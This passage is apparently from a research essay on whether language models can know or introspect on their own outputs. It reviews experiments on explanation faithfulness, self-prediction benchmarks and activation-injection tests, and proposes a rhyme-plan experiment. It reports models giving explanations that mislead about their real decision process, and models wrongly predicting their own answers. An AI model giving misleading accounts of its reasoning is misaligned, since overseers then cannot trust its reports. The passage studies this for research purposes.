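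Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its verdict. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on another patient, who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the gain in accuracy from the explanation as a share of the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, for instance, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20 per cent.

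The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, and the models' explanations produced between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement. They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the figures were 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Most of the benefit therefore did not require self-knowledge. Similarity between models in the same family may explain part of the remaining difference, since the replacements all came from other families.

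Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one moral dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight on and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Someone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

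Random sampling could explain such failures, since nobody can fully predict a model that answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues checked this by asking two models the same questions many times and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always knew their most likely answers. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved 35.6 per cent of the possible improvement, while this predictor would have achieved 77.8 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9 and 91.0 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from what the explanations failed to convey about how the models decide, rather than from random sampling.

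### Failing to foresee a changed answer

The benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) includes the newest models in these experiments. It compares what models predict about their behaviour with what they do, but does not examine how they arrive at their predictions. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini in all ten. But when asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said it would not.

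This example counts against the idea that models can always simulate themselves. A faithful simulation of the response to the altered problem would have produced 622. The models' predictions may instead have been based on whether the statement *ought* to change the answer. It is easier to see that it ought not to when a question presents the statement as a possible disturbance.

In another example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a certain task was to use at least one built-in function from a list. It estimated 92 per cent, reasoning that max() was the usual choice for this problem. Only one of the five programs it wrote used any of the listed functions. If the true rate had been 92 per cent, a set of five programs would include so few uses about twice in 10,000 tries. The model seems to have described how programmers generally write such code, including the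 alternative it actually preferred, and mistaken the general habit for its own.

If an edit changes a model's answers in only 5 per cent of cases, the model can score 95 per cent by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that uses only the overall frequencies. By this measure, current models have some skill at all of this but are far from perfect, and the models that are strongest overall do not always score best. Training improved the overall scores of models from three open families, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. The researchers do not call the improvement introspection, because their experiments across models suggest that it may not come from privileged access.

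### Disowning a word

Lindsey changes the network's activations directly, so he knows what is in them and can compare that with what the model reports. To get a pattern for a concept such as bread, he records the activations just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then adds this pattern to the activations while the model works on something else.

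His most relevant experiment for self-surprise tests whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone has put into its mouth.

1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind.
2. Before the model can respond, the experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually say it was an accident.
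4. The experimenter repeats the test, but adds the pattern for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence. The model now accepts the word as intended more often, and may invent a reason for having thought of bread.

The model's verdict thus depends partly on its state before the word appeared. Lindsey used 50 combinations of sentence and word and ran several controls. In one, he added the pattern for a different random word to check that the match with the inserted word mattered, and not just the disturbance. Adding the pattern for "bread" only after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. The model could also still copy out the sentence, so the added pattern had not simply replaced the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many others.

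Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a machine surprised by its own output. The model detects that a word does not fit what its earlier state made likely. But the word only looked like the model's own output, and the model detected the mismatch afterwards. The experiment does not show that the model could have named the word it was going to output.

The experiment also leaves open what information the model uses. It might use an intention, meaning a representation of the word it was about to give, or it might work out again, when asked, which word the sentence would suggest. The added pattern might affect that calculation too, by making the sentence seem related to bread, even though the model can still copy the sentence correctly. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between reading a finished intention and recomputing everything from the text.

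The test would come closer to real self-surprise if the experimenter let the sampler draw the answer and selected the cases in which it happened to draw a very unlikely word. That word would be the system's own output, even though the network's earlier state had favoured others. If the model labelled such words as unintended as often as the planted ones, it would be detecting improbable words rather than outside interference.

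### Detecting an intrusion or just an oddity

Lindsey also told models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

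Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test without monitoring its internal states as such. In the original trials, "something altered my activations" is true exactly when "something about my state is unusual" is true. They therefore added trials in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but do not alter its activations. They used open models because people outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations.

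Two of these models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and many correct detections, but they also often classified the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulated prompts, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the original test cannot establish introspection, but they leave open whether the models are capable of it.

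Singh and colleagues make a more general point with an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports might be very reliable, but it would only be reacting to a number. They think introspection in a strong sense also requires a representation *about* another internal state, and that reports alone can never show that a system has one. Researchers would have to find that representation in the network.

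Sensitivity to oddities does not explain the disowned word so easily. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word also makes the model's state unusual, and Lindsey counted only how much less the model disowned the word with the matching pattern than with either an unrelated pattern or no added pattern. The effect depended on whether the pattern matched the word. Singh and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so it is unknown whether a prompt about an obsession with bread would have the same effect as the added pattern.

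Some other apparent successes don't require access to internal states. In one task that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model is given statements that contradict what it has learned, such as "Rome is the capital of France", and has to predict how strongly its own activations favour each version. Gemma 3 27B was right about the version it had learned in 48 per cent of cases. A simple classifier given only the names, and none of the model's later processing, was right in 57 per cent.

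Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations without clues from the conversation. The model has to repeat one fixed sentence for up to 50 turns and raise a score it receives after each turn. It is not told that the score comes from its activations, and nothing in the conversation reveals what the score measures. Four models showed only small effects, which were inconsistent across three datasets. Lindsey's models did strengthen their representation of aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, but their instructions named the concept.

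In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids self-reports and tests whether models can act on knowledge of their internal states, for example by delegating a question they are likely to get wrong. He finds increasingly strong evidence of such abilities in models released since early 2024, though the abilities remain limited.

### Habits, simulation and plans

A correct self-prediction can come from at least three sources, and an experiment that measures only accuracy cannot tell them apart.

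| Source of the prediction | What the model has before the output | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of tendencies | a general fact, such as a taste for risk | *Tell Me About Yourself*; much of what Mayne and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured |
| Self-simulation | a result it has just worked out | the short answers that Binder and colleagues studied |
| Access to a plan | a word or choice that will shape later output | possibly the disowned word in Lindsey's experiment |

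The rhyme experiment is missing from the table because it found a plan without testing whether the model could report it.

A machine can usually know its tendencies without knowing its output in advance. For example, a model that knows it takes risks can expect to make a risky choice before it has worked out the particular case. But if the tendency has no exceptions, that expectation may be as good as knowledge.

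Self-simulation counts against the claim only if "in advance" means before printing. A network that works out "Fuji" to report its second letter, "u", has already done the computation, like any machine that first runs its procedure privately. The failure on stories suggests that this method soon stops working as answers get longer.

Planning is the strongest evidence against the claim, because the network represents a later word before it has computed the words that lead up to it. However, it has still had to select that later word. Its representation of the word is reliable enough to count as knowledge only if the sampled text usually follows the plan. One improbable token sampled mid-line could make the planned rhyme impossible.

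Extending the rhyme experiment could distinguish the three. Researchers would run a model at temperature zero, give it the first line of a couplet, and stop it at the line break. They would then identify the planned word and save the model's state. From that state, one copy would write the next line, and another would name the word that line will end with before writing anything else. The copies must be separate because a prediction stated before the line would become part of the text and could lead the model to end the line with that word.

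The researchers would then repeat this with three changes. They could replace the planned "rabbit" with "green" in the activations at the line break. They could stop the reporting copy from reading those activations while still letting it read the first line. Or they could make a small edit to the first line that changes the rhyme the model actually chooses, in a way they would not expect from its usual habits.

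| Source of the report | Plan replaced by "green" | Plan unreadable | First line edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendencies | still "rabbit" | still "rabbit" | misses the change |
| Simulation from the text | still "rabbit" | still "rabbit" | follows the change |
| Reading the plan | "green" | no better than a guess | follows the change |

Real models may mix these methods. A simulation might pick up "green" from the altered activations, so researchers would need the results from all three changes. A report that followed the switch to "green" would also answer Song's objection about similar models, because a closely related model that saw only the first line would have no information about the switch, however well it could imitate the model that wrote the couplet.
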